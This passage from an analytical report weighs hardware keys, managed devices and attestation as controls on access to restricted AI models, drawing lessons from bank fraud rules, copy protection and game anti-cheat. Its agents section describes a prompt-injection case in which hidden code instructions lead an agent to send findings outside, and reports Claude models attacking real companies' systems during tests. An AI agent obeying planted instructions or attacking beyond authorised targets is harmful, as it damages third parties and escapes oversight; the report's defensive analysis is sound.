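Anthropic could have used managed devices to identify a user's employer but not the user's nationality, since an American company may well give a laptop to a Canadian engineer. The employer could have refused certificates to laptops assigned to foreign staff, but access would then have depended on its personnel records, which Anthropic would have had to trust. Full attestation would not have helped, because the hashes in a start-up record identify software rather than the user. The laptop's location would not have helped either, because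 the order covered foreigners living in the United States.

Much of the affected use also happened without a person signing in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that such an order can reach API calls, models built into internal tools, and autonomous agents. A server in Ohio might send a request to Fable 5 because an employee in Germany clicked a button. That request could break the order even if the server correctly attested to its software.

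Around the time of the order, Anthropic revised its privacy policy so that from July 8 it could ask users of its consumer plans to verify their age or identity. Techzine guessed that the company wanted to use these checks to bring the two models back, but Anthropic had not answered questions about the change. The policy does not cover business customers. An employer is better placed than Anthropic to know who is using its accounts.

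The problem could return with other models. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Providers can enforce a limit by organisation much more easily than one by nationality, because they already keep a list of approved organisations.

### Approved insiders

The contractor's employee in the Mythos Preview case reportedly shared access with friends. A more harmful insider would keep that access to himself. For example, a penetration tester could pass the identity and background checks, sign in with his own key, and work on a managed laptop with a start-up record that shows no problems. If he asked the model for an exploit against a client's product, as he does most weeks, but this time sold it, every device check would still correctly pass.

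The key would make it harder for him to claim afterwards that a stranger had used his account, though he could still blame malware. The managed laptop would give his employer some chance of stopping him, because its software can block USB sticks or record that he sent a file to a personal address. He could get round that by photographing the screen. Attesting the laptop's software would make no difference, since he doesn't need to change it.

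A firm can do more by limiting what one person may do alone. It could require a colleague to approve each new target before the model helps to attack it, and check requests against the firm's signed contracts. The provider can also monitor for misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators disrupted malicious operations in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks and fraud, between December 2025 and August 2026. Monitoring therefore catches some misuse, but the cases investigators found cannot show how many they missed.

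In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If it works well, a firm will have less reason to offer device evidence instead of letting the provider monitor for misuse.

### Agents under someone else's influence

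An AI agent can cause the same trouble even when no one in the firm means harm. Suppose the researcher asks an agent on her attested laptop to review a client's code, and an outsider has hidden instructions in the code, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant. The agent might then send its findings to an outside address, and her key and laptop would still pass every check.

Agents can also exceed their authority without an outsider's help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. All four tests came from the same evaluation partner, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard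 in such tests.

The testers had authorised attacks on simulated targets, but the models attacked real ones. Checking the computers would not have revealed the difference. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million found no other case as serious.

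A hardware key does little to control an agent that runs after its owner has signed in. The system could require a touch of the key before each risky action, but a person who gets fifty such requests a day will soon stop reading them. Managing the machine is more useful, because an administrator can restrict which addresses the agent may contact. Anthropic already asks customers in its upper two tiers to declare that they restrict outbound traffic. Such a restriction would probably stop the researcher's agent from sending her findings to a stranger, but an agent could still do damage at an approved address.

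Before the provider lets the agent start, attestation could confirm that the approved network filter has loaded. In Anthropic's tests, this would have helped only if the measurements had included the misconfigured setting, and part of a network's configuration usually lies outside the machine being measured.

### Which threats device checks address

The table covers these cases and two ordinary ones from earlier, a stolen password and malware on an approved laptop. Its entries are inferences and assume that the provider enforces each check everywhere the model is available.

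| Threat | Hardware key | Managed device | Full attestation | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen password | Prevents it | Prevents it, if sign-in needs the device's certificate | Prevents it only if the account is tied to a registered device | Hardware key |
| Malware on an approved laptop | No change | Costlier | Costlier if the malware alters start-up software | Device management, with monitoring |
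| Contractor sharing access, as with Mythos Preview | Slightly costlier; no change for an API key | Much costlier | Little beyond a managed device | Permissions for each model, enforced at the contractor |
| Fraudulent accounts in bulk | Slightly costlier | Little change | Costlier in an app, little change for an API | Checks on the customer's business, and monitoring across accounts |
| User of a barred nationality | No change alone | No change without personnel records | No change | Identity documents |
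| Approved insider | No change, but better evidence afterwards | Somewhat costlier | No change | Second approvals and monitoring |
| Misdirected agent | No change, unless each action needs a touch | Can limit the damage | Can confirm that the limits loaded | Narrow permissions and monitoring |

Device checks work best when an attacker needs a machine he doesn't have or control. That is true of most account theft and some careless sharing. Of the three events, only the Mythos Preview incident fits, and there the rule would have had to apply to a contractor. The distillation campaigns called for checks on customers and their traffic, and the June directive called for checks on passports.

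The checks also make the other controls more useful. If a provider sees strange activity on an approved tester's account and has verified only her password, the user could be a thief anywhere in the world. Verifying that her key and her employer's laptop were both present narrows the likely causes to the tester herself, malware on that laptop, or an agent she left running. The provider can suspend the account and call her employer, who can examine the laptop.

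## What banks learned from binding accounts to devices

AI companies have published no results from their device rules, but banks have tied accounts to phones for years, across hundreds of millions of customers. Banks can also count many of their failures, because victims notice missing money.

### How a bank ties a payment to a phone

The European Union's payment law requires strong customer authentication (SCA) for most electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

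When the security researcher installs her bank's app on a new phone, the bank first checks that she is the account holder, perhaps with her card and a card reader. In a typical design, the app then registers a hardware-bound key with the bank. When she pays a plumber €900, the app shows her the amount and the payee, she unlocks the key with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the details to produce a code. Under the EU's "dynamic linking" rule, the code works only for that amount and that payee, so a criminal who intercepts it cannot send the money elsewhere. A security key used to sign in to an AI service gives less protection, because one touch opens a session in which she can send hundreds of requests.

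The EU's technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, also require banks to have ways to check that nobody has tampered with the app or the device, and to limit the damage if somebody has. They do not require banks to refuse every modified phone.

SCA also does not require a hardware-bound key. A code sent by text message qualifies because it is evidence that the customer has her SIM card. European fraud figures for SCA therefore combine strong and weak methods, so they are only indirect evidence about device binding.

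### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments.

Within the EEA, card payments without strong customer authentication (SCA) had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Where the seller's payment company was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. Among bank transfers, however, those with SCA had the higher fraud rate.

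Bank transfers show why this is not a controlled experiment. Banks may skip SCA for payments they have reason to think are safe, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts or to payees on her trusted list. Companies that pay through secure corporate systems are also exempt, and their fraud rate is about 0.0001 per cent. The transfers without SCA therefore include some of the safest in Europe, and would probably have a low fraud rate whether or not SCA reduced fraud in the rest.

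For cards, the bias may run in the other direction. A criminal with a list of stolen card numbers will look for sellers who don't ask for a second proof. The EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters aim at commonly exempted payments. If so, part of the gap between the two groups comes from fraud that moved from protected payments to unprotected ones, and the gap overstates how much fraud SCA prevented overall.

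EBA (2025) highlights that card fraud was 17 times higher than for domestic payments when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require SCA. But these payments also differ from domestic ones in other ways. For example, banks in different countries cooperate less well against criminals. Even card payments that used SCA had a much higher fraud rate when they went outside the EEA. The full data also begin only in 2022, after the rules took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

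The EBA and ECB conclude that SCA has reduced fraud. They are probably right, given how SCA works and how consistent the card figures are, but the data cannot show by how much.

Chip cards show more clearly what a hardware key does. A criminal can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card, but can't easily copy the secret in its chip. In the UK, losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance, the banking trade body, attributes the decline, which began in 2008, to chips. Losses from purchases made online, by phone or by post, where the seller never reads the chip, were £423.5 million in 2025, close to their 2016 level.

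### Victims who pay from their own phones

A criminal who cannot imitate the researcher's phone can still try to persuade her to use it for him. He calls her, says he is from her bank's fraud department, and tells her to move her savings to a "safe account" that is actually his. She opens her own app and approves the payment with her fingerprint, which produces a signature that correctly covers the amount and his account number. UK banks call this authorised fraud because the account holder approved the payment, and they use "unauthorised fraud" for cases where somebody else makes the payment.

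The last row of the table comes from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports UK Finance's newest figures. The other rows come from UK Finance's annual report.

| Period | Unauthorised fraud | Authorised fraud | Authorised share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m | 35% |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m | 44% |
| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m | 40% |
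| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m | 39% |
| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m | 39% |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m | 45% |
| First half of 2026 | £343.5m | £316.0m | 48% |

Fraud that relies on persuading victims to make a payment accounts for a growing share of losses, though not steadily. Losses from this authorised fraud jumped in 2021, fell for two years and then rose again. Better device security may have pushed criminals towards it, but social media has also given them new ways to find victims, and two thirds of cases begin online. Some of the 2025 losses belong to earlier years, because investment scams can take years to come to light.

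European transfers show a similar change. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65 per cent of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024, while the total rose by 24 per cent to €2.5 billion. This implies that losses from manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. Irish payment fraud of all kinds also grew by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

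UK banks have had some success against scams that persuade customers to send money, when the bank can check what the scammer claims. If a criminal sends a home buyer new account details and says they are her solicitor's, her bank can compare the solicitor's name with the name on the account and warn her if they differ. The share of authorised fraud losses that comes from this kind of misdirected payment has fallen from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter. The check doesn't help when a customer knows whom she is paying but believes his lies about an investment. Investment scams cost UK victims £221.5 million in 2025, the most on record.

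An approved penetration tester could fall for the same kind of trick. A criminal poses as a hospital's head of security, shows her a forged contract and hires her to test the hospital's systems. She signs in with her own key on a healthy, managed laptop, and sends him a report containing a working exploit. Every device check is accurate, but a call to the hospital, on a number she looked up herself, would probably have exposed him.

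Persuasion also undermines device binding at enrolment. UK Finance reports that criminals talk customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the passcodes to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. The wallet may be on the criminal's phone, which the payment system then treats as a genuine device for that card.

Some account holders knowingly let criminals move money through their accounts. Banks call these people money mules, and UK Finance's members disrupted 12,438 of them in 2025. Device binding doesn't stop mules, just as it doesn't stop a researcher who gets approval for a model in order to sell access.

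A genuine signature can leave a fraud victim worse off, because her bank may take it as proof that she authorised the payment. European customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. The EBA and ECB suggest that one reason may be that some banks treat every payment approved with strong customer authentication as one the customer authorised. An AI provider could make the same mistake after malware or a con man misused a researcher's approved account, and ban her because her key was present.

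### Singapore's delays and Vietnam's bans

Singapore has focused on the registration of new phones. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, announced in July 2024 that the major retail banks would stop accepting one-time passwords at login from customers who had activated a digital token on their phones. These customers sign in with the token instead, so they have no login code that a criminal could trick them into revealing.

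The authority's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, also requires banks to block high-risk actions, such as adding a payee or raising a transfer limit, for at least 12 hours after someone activates a token. If a criminal activates a token on his own phone, the real customer has that time to notice the bank's alert and object. OpenAI's 48-hour wait after someone uses a recovery key works similarly. A provider could also make users wait after registering any new key before they can use the most dangerous model.

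The framework also requires a bank to repay a phishing victim if the bank neglected one of its duties, but it does not cover victims who authorised the payment themselves. This leaves out much of the problem, because in most of the scam cases that Singapore's police reported for 2024, the victims had transferred the money themselves. Police put losses that year at about S$1.1 billion, a record, but nearly all of them came before the framework took effect, so they don't measure its results.

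Vietnam goes much further in checking the phone itself. The State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular 77/2025/TT-NHNN* (2025) amended the country's online banking rules and extended them to mobile money services. Its device requirements took effect on March 1, 2026. According to LuatVietnam's *Circular No. 77/2025/TT-NHNN "tightens" online banking security from March 1, 2026*, banking apps must disconnect or stop working when they detect any of three broad conditions on the phone.

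One is a modified operating system, which includes jailbroken iPhones and Android phones that are rooted or have an unlocked bootloader. Another is tampering with the app, for example by adding malicious code. The third is the presence of tools for inspecting or imitating a phone. According to The Saigon Times, these include debuggers, emulators, virtual machines and an active Android Debug Bridge, which lets a connected computer control the phone. At least every three months, banks must also assess the security of the app versions they allow. Customers who activate the app on a new phone cannot install an old version.

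Banks have some discretion in practice, or at least claim it. NCB, a Vietnamese bank, told customers that its apps would display warnings on risky devices and "may LIMIT or DENY ACCESS". Hai Phong News' *Rooted, jailbroken phones barred from banking apps from March 1* (2026) links modified phones to grey-market imports, so some people who lose access may have bought a cheap phone without knowing it had been modified.

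A fall in Vietnamese fraud during 2026 would be hard to attribute to these checks because another measure had begun two months earlier. VietNamNet's *Biometric deadline nears, millions of accounts face online suspension from 2026* reported that banks were suspending online transactions for customers who had not completed biometric identity checks.

Vietnam's list would also be a poor fit for AI access for security work. A debugger or a virtual machine is suspicious on a phone used to pay bills, but security researchers need both for their jobs. A provider that copied the list for laptops would turn away many of the people the programme is meant to serve.

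### South Korea's required security software

European banks mostly rely on security features that phone makers build in. South Korean banks had customers install extra software on their PCs, and attackers used that software to break in.

The arrangement began when the South Korean government, worried about 1990s limits on the length of encryption keys, set up its own security system for online banking, according to *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011). (Anderson is the same Ross Anderson who criticised trusted computing.) Customers had to install add-ons that used Microsoft's ActiveX, so almost everyone in the country used Internet Explorer. Kim and colleagues surveyed people who banked both in Korea and elsewhere, and found that the Korean measures made banking considerably harder to use.

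A second generation of programs eventually replaced ActiveX, but customers still had to install them. The programs are supposed to encrypt communications, stop malware from recording keystrokes, and scan for viruses. Palant (2023), in *South Korea's banking security intermediate conclusions*, doubted that they made much sense even if they worked as intended. One antivirus product did not start until the customer opened a banking website, so it could not prevent an earlier infection from another site.

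In 2023, North Korean hackers exploited one of these programs, INISAFE, which handles the certificates Koreans use to sign electronically. South Korea's intelligence service estimated the program was on more than 10 million PCs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking... 'Gongdong Injeungseo' Inisafe (Comprehensive)*. Because websites installed it automatically, many users may not have known they had it.

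Attacks of this kind prompted the most thorough study of the software so far, *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference. The researchers, from three Korean universities and the security company Theori, looked at the programs' design, searched them for flaws, and studied how people used them.

They found a problem in the basic design. A browser normally confines each website to a sandbox, which keeps the site from reaching the user's files or other programs. Korean banks wanted security functions that the sandbox does not allow, so the programs they require run outside it and give websites a channel to them. If such a program has a flaw, a malicious website may be able to exploit it through the same channel and bypass protections the browser would otherwise enforce.

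The team found 19 serious vulnerabilities in seven widely used programs. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could record keystrokes, intercept encrypted traffic, steal certificates or run their own code on the computer. The software was supposed to prevent some of these attacks.

In the team's online survey of 400 people, 97.4 per cent had installed such software to use financial services, and 59.3 per cent of those said they did not know what it did. The researchers also examined 48 users' computers and found an average of nine of these programs on each. Many were versions from 2022 or earlier, which made the problem worse. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fix from the software maker could take years to reach everyone. The study did not measure whether the software had prevented more fraud than it caused.

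Few governments have tried anything similar. Yun and colleagues cite China's Green Dam and Kazakhstan's Qaznet as earlier attempts to make people safer by putting software on their devices. Both were withdrawn or blocked. They want South Korea to replace its non-standard programs with web standards and the security built into modern browsers, according to *In South Korea, mandatory financial security software becomes a backdoor*, an article from KAIST, one of the universities involved.

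An AI provider that wants to check devices can avoid most of this trouble by using what the device already has, such as a security key, a TPM or Apple's App Attest. It should be much more reluctant to write its own checking program and require every approved customer to run it with deep access to their computers. Attackers would know that each copy was on the computer of someone with access to an exploit-writing model. Device management services carry some of the same risk, because an attacker who breaks into one may gain control of every laptop it manages. But each firm chooses its own service, so a flaw in one product would not expose all of a provider's customers at once.

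### Swift and the Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank. They used its credentials to send payment orders over Swift's interbank network to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the country's reserves. The 35 orders came to $951 million. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared into casinos.

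The thieves sent the orders through a member bank's own connection, so they did not have to break into Swift's network. Malware on the bank's computers helped hide the evidence from its staff. An AI provider would be in a similar position to Swift if intruders took over a computer at a testing firm with Red approval.

Swift did not own its members' computers and could not inspect them all, so it began by having members report on their own security. It launched the Customer Security Programme later in 2016 and published 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones. For example, members had to separate the computers that ran Swift's software from the rest of the office network and use multi-factor authentication. They had until the end of 2017 to declare whether they complied, and have had to renew the declaration regularly since.

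Banks can ask to see one another's declarations to Swift and take them into account when deciding whom to do business with. Swift can also tell a member's financial supervisor if the member fails to declare or comply. A bank therefore has reasons to take its declaration seriously even if Swift never visits. The AI companies' customers have less to fear from one another. A testing firm doesn't depend on its rivals' laptops, so the AI provider is probably the only organisation that will read the firm's declaration.

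Declarations did not end such thefts. In May 2018, five months after the first deadline, Banco de Chile lost about $10 million through fraudulent transfers. One case cannot show whether the bank's declaration was wrong, whether the controls were too weak, or whether the programme had prevented other thefts.

From 2021, Swift required an independent assessment to support each declaration. The assessor can be an outside firm or the member's own internal audit, risk or compliance department, provided it is independent of the staff who make the declaration. Allowing internal assessors keeps the cost down for small banks, but internal assessors have some reason to be lenient with their colleagues.

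Swift took about five years after the theft to make independent checks compulsory. It had to get more than 11,000 institutions in some 200 countries to comply, and many of them had little money for security. Anthropic relies on what its customers declare about their device controls. Its upper two tiers have so few users that it could ask for an assessment of each customer's laptops within a year and have its own staff read every assessment.

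Swift's list of controls may be as useful a model as its assessments. An assessor can test whether a named group of computers is separate from the office network, but will struggle to test for "managed devices" if nobody has defined the term. Swift also revises its controls and has made some mandatory after first listing them as advisory, which gives members time to prepare. Google similarly tightened its device rules in stages.

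### Where the banking comparison breaks down

A bank can often undo the harm to a customer by refunding her money. Since October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to reimburse victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, as Seers reported for Reuters. UK Finance says victims got back 88 per cent of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. For 2025 as a whole, including losses outside the rules, City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* puts repayments at £354.3 million, about 61 per cent of the money lost.

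Reimbursement also gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. An independent review for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator found that the regulator's policies had reduced losses and brought net benefits in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). UK Finance, however, reported a 19 per cent rise in authorised fraud for 2025. Both could be right if losses would have risen even more without the policies, and the two sets of figures also differ in the payments and months they cover.

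AI companies have no comparable way to put things right. If a criminal uses a stolen account to write an exploit that shuts down a hospital's computers, the provider could pay compensation, but patients would still have missed treatment. The provider also could not recall the exploit, which the criminal may sell or use again.

Banks can therefore tolerate a level of failure that an AI provider might not. In 2024, about one in 6,500 payments with European cards was fraudulent, and the average fraudulent payment was €76. A bank can cover such losses from its income and accept them in exchange for letting people pay quickly. For a model that writes exploits, the worst case matters more than the average, because one misused session could do more damage than thousands of fraudulent card payments. This gives AI providers a reason to use stricter checks than a bank would, at least for the few customers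 with the most dangerous access.

Banks also learn about many of their failures. The researcher sees an unfamiliar payment on her statement and complains, her bank records the fraud, and regulators eventually calculate a fraud rate for each type of payment. The hospital in the example would know that someone had attacked it, but would probably not know that a model had helped or whose account the attacker had used. Without reports from victims, a provider cannot easily tell whether a new device rule has reduced misuse or only the number of customers.

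A bank sees the amount, payee and time of every payment it processes, and it can hold a suspicious one while it calls the customer. An AI provider may see the whole request, which is often more informative than a payment, but it does not see what the customer does with the answer. If the customer is exempt from data retention, the provider may have no record of the request by the time a victim reports an attack.

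## What copy protection and online games show

Unlike most bank customers, who want their bank's device check to work because it protects their money, people who copy films or cheat at games want the checks on their own hardware to fail. An AI provider has the same problem with a customer who got approval in order to share or sell access. Film companies have dealt with customers who want to defeat their checks since the 1990s, and some game publishers now use the same TPM checks that an AI provider might.

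### From DVDs to streaming

Film companies encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System and gave licensed player makers the keys. In 1999, a group of programmers that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, released a program that decrypted the discs. The maker of one licensed software player had failed to keep its key secret, and the encryption itself was weak. The film companies could not switch to a better system, because the players people already owned could not have read the new discs.

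The designers of AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, planned for leaks. The body that licenses AACS can revoke a player's keys so that they can't open newly made discs. In 2007, hackers published keys they had obtained from software players. The licensing body revoked them, and users of those players had to install an update to watch new releases. Within weeks, hackers had got round the replacement as well. Revocation also did not protect discs already sold.

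HDCP encrypts the picture on its way from a player to a screen. In September 2010, someone anonymously published its master key, and Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that it was real. Anyone with the master key can calculate working keys for any number of devices, so a pirate whose key stops working can make another. The equivalent for attestation would be if all of AMD's server chips shared one root seed and someone published it. The lasting remedy was a newer version of HDCP, which older screens could not use.

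Streaming services now set picture quality according to how well a device protects the video. Widevine, Google's copy protection system, has three security levels. At the highest, L1, the device decrypts and processes video inside a trusted execution environment. At the lowest, L3, ordinary software does both, and many services send L3 devices only standard-definition video. Researchers have broken L3 more than once, but on those services this exposes only the standard-definition version. If the L1 keys for a phone model leak, a service can send that model lower-quality video instead of cutting off its owners.

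Grading access should work better for AI models than it does for films. A pirate with a standard-definition copy still has the whole film. But if an ordinary model's safeguards work, a criminal who can reach only that model will be refused the exploit he asks for, rather than given a worse version of it.

### Why one copy is enough

A film's protection has to hold on every device that can play it. Say that *n* people watch a film, and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of making an unprotected copy and sharing it. The chance that no copy gets out is

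(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of ten million viewers has an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking the protection, the chance that none of them does is about one in 22,000. The protection almost certainly fails even though it stops all but about ten viewers, because once one copy is out, nobody else needs to break anything. Fixing the flaw afterward does not bring the copy back.

Such copies spread widely. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, puts the potential lost revenue at $8.17 billion for American productions and $3.72 billion for Japanese ones. These figures assume that one in every hundred views of a post led to someone watching the video and cost the owner revenue. Halving that share would halve the estimated losses, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

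Some of what a model produces can, like a film, be used by anyone who gets a copy. If the security researcher's working exploit for a popular program leaks, closing her account won't stop other people from running it. The exploit loses value as people install the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would keep their value, so one leaked answer in biology could be worse than one in cybersecurity.

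Some answers, such as a review of one client's private code, are of little use to anyone else. A thief who gets into the client's session also doesn't get the model. If the provider shuts him out after an hour, he keeps the answers he has but needs a new way in to get more. Device checks are therefore more useful against someone who needs a model's help for weeks than against someone who needs a single answer.

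A provider can also keep *n* small. Even if each of the 100 users allowed in Anthropic's upper two tiers had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a particular dangerous answer, a thousand times the chance in the film example, there would still be a 90 per cent chance that nobody leaked it.

### What a delay is worth

Copy protection that eventually fails can still pay for itself. Publishers use Denuvo, a program that makes PC games harder to copy, mainly to protect sales in the first weeks after release. They pay for it by subscription and often remove it after a few months (McNally, 2026, *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*).

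William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue this saves. His study, published online in 2024 in the journal *Entertainment Computing*, covers 86 games released with Denuvo on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Most publishers do not release sales figures, so he estimated relative sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

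He then compared games by when a crack (a version with the protection removed or disabled) appeared. This would be misleading if pirates cracked the best-selling games first, because the effect of a crack would be mixed up with the effect of popularity. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted an early crack and found none. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* notes that more expensive or better-liked games were not cracked sooner. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing as close to random, though a trait he did not measure might still have mattered.

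WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates by week:

| When the crack appears | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Week 6 | About 5% |
| Week 12 | Close to zero |

The estimates are consistent with each other if a crack reduces a game's remaining revenue by about a fifth. Losing 5 per cent of total revenue to a crack in week six would then mean that a quarter of the revenue was still to come. KitGuru's figure of around 19 per cent for the weekly loss also fits.

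News reports differ on what another pair of figures measures, a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent. According to heise online, they show how much a game's revenue fell in the first 12 weeks when pirates cracked it. TechSpot describes the 15 per cent as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected across all the games. TechSpot's reading makes more sense because KitGuru reports that Denuvo usually lasted the first 12 weeks. The median game would therefore have kept the full 20 per cent, while early cracks pulled the mean down.

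Volckmann saw "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. Denuvo also has drawbacks that a comparison of early and late cracks leaves out, because every game in the sample had it. Some people may refuse to buy a protected game. A Rotterdam School of Management (RSM) study suggested that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it, according to RSM's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet*. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) cites a case in which people who had paid for *Batman: Arkham Knight* couldn't play it because their computers couldn't reach Denuvo's server.

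The data also stop in 2022, and Denuvo has become much weaker since. At the end of 2025, pirates released a general way to bypass it. Players could use this on the day a game came out, but McNally says they had to turn off Windows security features, which put some people off. Then an anonymous hacker called voices38 began releasing ordinary cracks without this risk. Notebookcheck counted six newly cracked games in about 24 hours in early September 2026, five of them by voices38.

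Several of those six were years old, and by Volckmann's estimates their publishers lost almost nothing. Cracks matter when a game is new, and if pirates can now play most new games in the first week, Denuvo no longer gives publishers the delay they pay for.

The twelve-week figure reflects how quickly games sell, so it is not a guide to how long an AI provider should protect a model. A device rule's useful life depends on how soon defenders install updates and how soon open-weight models catch up.

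### Laws against circumvention

Copy protection has relied on law as well as technology. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work or supplying tools to do so. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2001. American film studios used section 1201 to make a hacker magazine take the DVD program off its website, but copies kept circulating, and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen.

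Denuvo's maker sued voices38 under the same section in September 2026. As McNally points out, the company doesn't own the games, so it cannot sue for copyright infringement, but section 1201 lets it sue over the bypassing of its copy protection. The suit lists 26 games and asks for damages and an order covering Denuvo's protection in past, present and future games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The company knew voices38 only by accounts on Discord, Reddit and Steam. The hacker replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal."

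*Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Denuvo's requests for information had produced nothing useful by late November, and that it planned to try cryptocurrency services, internet providers and a forum next. But the suit may have frightened others. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group behind the general bypass shut down after a member mentioned legal action as a concern.

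An AI provider that has checked a customer's passport knows whom to sue if the customer sells access. It would probably rely on its contract and on laws against breaking into computers, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyrighted works, and it is unsettled whether a model's weights or answers qualify.

Critics say the ban also stops people from doing useful things. McNally calls the act a "rights-removing stain of a law" that makes spurious legal action easy. In 2001, a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a talk about flaws in music protection after the recording industry warned of legal action. Makers of printers and garage-door openers sued companies that sold compatible parts, but the manufacturers eventually lost. Farmers who wanted to repair their own tractors had to ask for an exemption.

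The Librarian of Congress considers such exemptions every three years and has granted one for good-faith security research. In 2024, the Librarian rejected a request to exempt research into harmful behaviour by generative AI. The US Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came largely from the AI companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

This criticism matters for device rules because outside researchers found many of the failures in attestation, as they did with Estonia's identity cards. An AI company that threatened people for reverse-engineering its device checks would hear about fewer flaws, while criminals would keep looking for them.

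### Attestation in online games

An online game is more like a hosted AI model than a film is, because players have to connect to the publisher's servers, which can refuse them each time. Two common kinds of cheat are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. A cheat that works today may fail tomorrow, leaving its owner with nothing as lasting as a copied film.

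Activision began introducing TPM and Secure Boot checks in *Call of Duty* in August 2025, according to Windows Central's *Like Battlefield 6, Call of Duty Has Announced the Roll Out*. Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for *Battlefield 6*, released that autumn. Both publishers also use anti-cheat software that runs in the kernel. TechSpot says most players have come to accept such software, though it remains contentious because it gives another company access to low-level parts of the system.

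Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025), one of a series of posts about its anti-cheat system, explains why the company chose remote attestation. Cheaters can falsify the result of a check that runs entirely on their own PC, so Microsoft's servers do the checking instead. Activision introduced remote attestation with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* on November 14, 2025. It extended the TPM and Secure Boot requirements to another game, *Warzone*, in December, and strengthened attestation for ranked matches in February.

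Activision first said that PCs without these features could not run *Black Ops 7*. By June 2026 it had relaxed this rule. Players who fail attestation go into a separate pool from console players and PCs that pass, and can play only one selection of matches in each game (Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026)). If one member of a group fails, the whole group is treated as failing. This resembles OpenAI's rule that let members without a security key keep the ordinary models, except that honest players who fail attestation presumably now meet more cheaters.

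### Did cheating fall?

Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports that nearly 99 per cent of matches in the October 2025 public trial of *Black Ops 7* were free of cheaters, and that the median time to detect a cheater was under three matches. Remote attestation cannot explain these results, because Activision did not introduce it until the full release a month later. The trial did require a TPM and Secure Boot, and it used new machine-learning systems that look for inhuman aim. The results also leave out any cheaters Activision does not know about.

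Ban counts are also hard to interpret, because more bans could mean more cheating or better detection. Fragster reports that the studio behind the previous game, *Black Ops 6*, had banned more than 136,000 cheaters by January 2025. A later headline about *Black Ops 7*, in GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* coverage, put the number banned in part of one year at over 263,000.

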